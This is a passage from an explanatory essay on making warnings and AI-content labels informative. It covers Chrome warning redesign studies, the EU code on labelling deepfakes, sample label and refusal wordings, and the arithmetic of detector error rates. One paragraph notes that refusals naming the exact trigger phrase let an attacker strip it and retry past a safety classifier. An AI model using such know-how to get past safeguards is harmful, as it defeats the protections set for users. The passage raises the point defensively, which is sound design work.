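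Felt and colleagues then tested the wording and the visual design on users of early versions of Chrome. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the website behind the word "Advanced". The table shows how often users obeyed the warning by not continuing to the site:

| Text | Design | Obeyed the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
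| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, and the new design added another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the increase.

A deployer whose warnings are ignored could learn from this redesign, but compliance is a doubtful measure of its success because Felt and colleagues, like Akhawe and Felt before them, couldn't tell which warnings were false. The redesign made the alert more persuasive but hardly more informative, since the new text used the word "might" without indicating how often the warning was wrong.

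The team graded its warnings by reliability. It reserved red backgrounds for malware and phishing warnings, partly because these have far fewer false alarms than certificate warnings. The team feared that users who confused the two groups would lose trust in the more accurate one. This uses colour better than the terrorism scale did, because each colour marks a particular kind of warning and each warning comes with a recommended action.

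Felt and colleagues also found that the usual advice on writing warnings conflicts, because a warning is supposed to be short, simple and free of jargon but also specific and complete. They put a technical explanation behind "Advanced" and did not expect many people to read it. Few people tapped Meta's "AI info" label, so the most important fact has to be in the line that everybody sees.

### Europe's labels for AI content

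The European Union recently had to decide how specific labels for AI content should be. Its AI Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The duty, which took effect on 2 August 2026, also covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A voluntary code, published on 10 June, explains how to comply.

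Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the first draft of the Code of Practice, from December 2025, would have made deployers classify content as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The second draft dropped this distinction. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) presents the change as part of a simpler and more flexible approach and does not mention false alarms.

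The final code restores the distinction as an option. It comes with three free icons: one for fully generated content, one for human-made content that AI has partly modified, and a basic one for other cases or for use with the deployer's own words. ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, describes the accompanying text as "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED". Freshfields reports that in user tests in several countries, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly easier to notice and understand. This is unsurprising, since a bare symbol is about as vague as "AI info". The result doesn't show whether the extra word helped people judge what to believe.

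The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* gives an example of even more specific wording, in which "voices generated with" appears before the basic icon on a video. Viewers then know which part to doubt. If the same video were labelled "AI info" instead, they might distrust genuine pictures and believe a fabricated voice.

The code also requires deployers to make labels that people can recognise immediately, without tapping anything, no later than when they first see the content. A notice in a menu, like the one Meta uses for edited images, would not meet that standard. However, Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a platform that only hosts other people's content is generally not a deployer. The duty to label a deepfake then falls mainly on whoever used AI to make it.

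Under the same draft guidelines, routine edits such as colour correction and noise reduction generally need no label. This exemption would have spared many of the photographers who complained about the "Made with AI" label. It makes the label rarer and more informative, because the label then appears mainly on content that could deceive. However, AlgoSoc, a research programme, warns that people may take unlabelled content for untouched human work. It suggests a quality label that would explain how AI was used and what safeguards the publisher applied.

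The EU icons don't need to express doubt, because a publisher that labels its own deepfake knows how it was made. Software that labels other people's posts has to rely on evidence, so if Instagram finds an AI signal in a file and displays "AI + GENERATED", it presents a guess as a fact. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code requires companies that offer detection tools to present the results clearly. A clear result should include how often such results are wrong.

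### Writing the label or refusal

An informative alert tells people what the system detected, how sure it is, what it withheld and what they can do next. Few alerts have room for all four, and different readers need different parts. These invented examples show what a deployer could write:

| Situation | Vague wording | More informative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Retouched photograph | "AI info" | "The file's data suggests that an AI tool edited part of this photo" |
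| Image flagged by a detector | "May contain AI content" | "Possibly AI-generated. About 3 in 10 images with this label are" |
| Email from a possible impostor | "Be careful with this message" | "About 1 in 50 messages like this are scams. Call the sender on a number you already have before paying" |
| Question about medicines | General advice about reading labels | "This answer leaves out doses. A pharmacist can tell you what is safe" |
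| Question blocked by a safety classifier | "I can't help with that" | "A filter for dangerous biology blocked this. Most questions it blocks are harmless. You can rephrase yours or ask for a review" |

The email example includes a recommendation with the number because 1 in 50 sounds low, and many people who saw only the number would probably pay. Making the phone call is worthwhile if falling for the scam would be more than 49 times as bad as making an unnecessary call.

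For the two chatbot questions, telling users what was withheld is more useful than telling them the probability, because they can then look for the missing information elsewhere. Anthropic's fallback notices serve the same purpose. Acknowledging that most blocked questions are harmless makes the block seem less like an accusation.

Specific refusals carry a security risk because if a chatbot identifies the exact phrase that triggered a block, an attacker can remove it and try again. Naming the subject and the kind of detail withheld gives away much less, since anyone asking about pathogens can guess that the subject triggered the block. Deployers can reasonably keep the score and the threshold secret while publishing how often the block is wrong.

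A deployer must also work out the number honestly. The true chance of harm depends on the base rate, so a detector score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance. The deployer can estimate the chance by having reviewers check a random sample of cases that recently received the same label. If they find that 120 of 400 labelled images are AI-generated, the deployer can write "about 3 in 10", with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If they find 12 of only 40, the margin is about 14 points, and "between 1 and 5 in 10" would be more honest. The deployer has to repeat the check whenever the detector or the mix of content changes. Without such a sample, it should describe the evidence and leave out the number.

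### When finer categories add errors

Every additional category gives a detector another way to be wrong. "AI info" is true of any picture made or edited with AI, but a system that has to label pictures "generated" or "edited" will sometimes mislabel them, giving the photographers who objected to "Made with AI" reason to complain again. Garina points out that the line between deepfakes and ordinary editing still depends on case-by-case judgement and that, according to the code, forensic detection is not yet reliable enough.

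Whether the extra errors are worthwhile depends on how well the detector can tell the categories apart. Take the 240 images that carried the broad label in the earlier example, of which AI generated 90 and people retouched 150. Suppose the system now labels each one "generated" or "edited":

| | "AI info" on everything | Two labels, right 90% of the time | Two labels, right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
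| Wrong labels | 0 | 24 | 108 |
| Chance that an image labelled "generated" is generated | – | 84% | 42% |
| Chance that an image labelled "edited" is generated | – | 6% | 33% |
| Chance that an image labelled "AI info" is generated | 37.5% | – | – |

With the better detector, 24 images get a wrong label, but viewers learn far more than they would from "AI info". With the worse one, almost half of the labels are wrong, and viewers learn almost nothing from them. Meta would be right to keep a vague label if its detector were only as good as the worse one.

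Even the better detector labels 15 retouched photographs "generated", and those mistakes do the most harm to the photographers. The deployer can avoid most of them by using "generated" only when the evidence is strong and "made or edited with AI" for everything else. Suppose 70 generated images and 3 retouched photographs meet that standard. An image labelled "generated" then has a 96% chance of being generated, compared with 12% for an image with the broader label. The only wrong labels are those on the 3 retouched photographs, because every image with the broader label was made or edited with AI.
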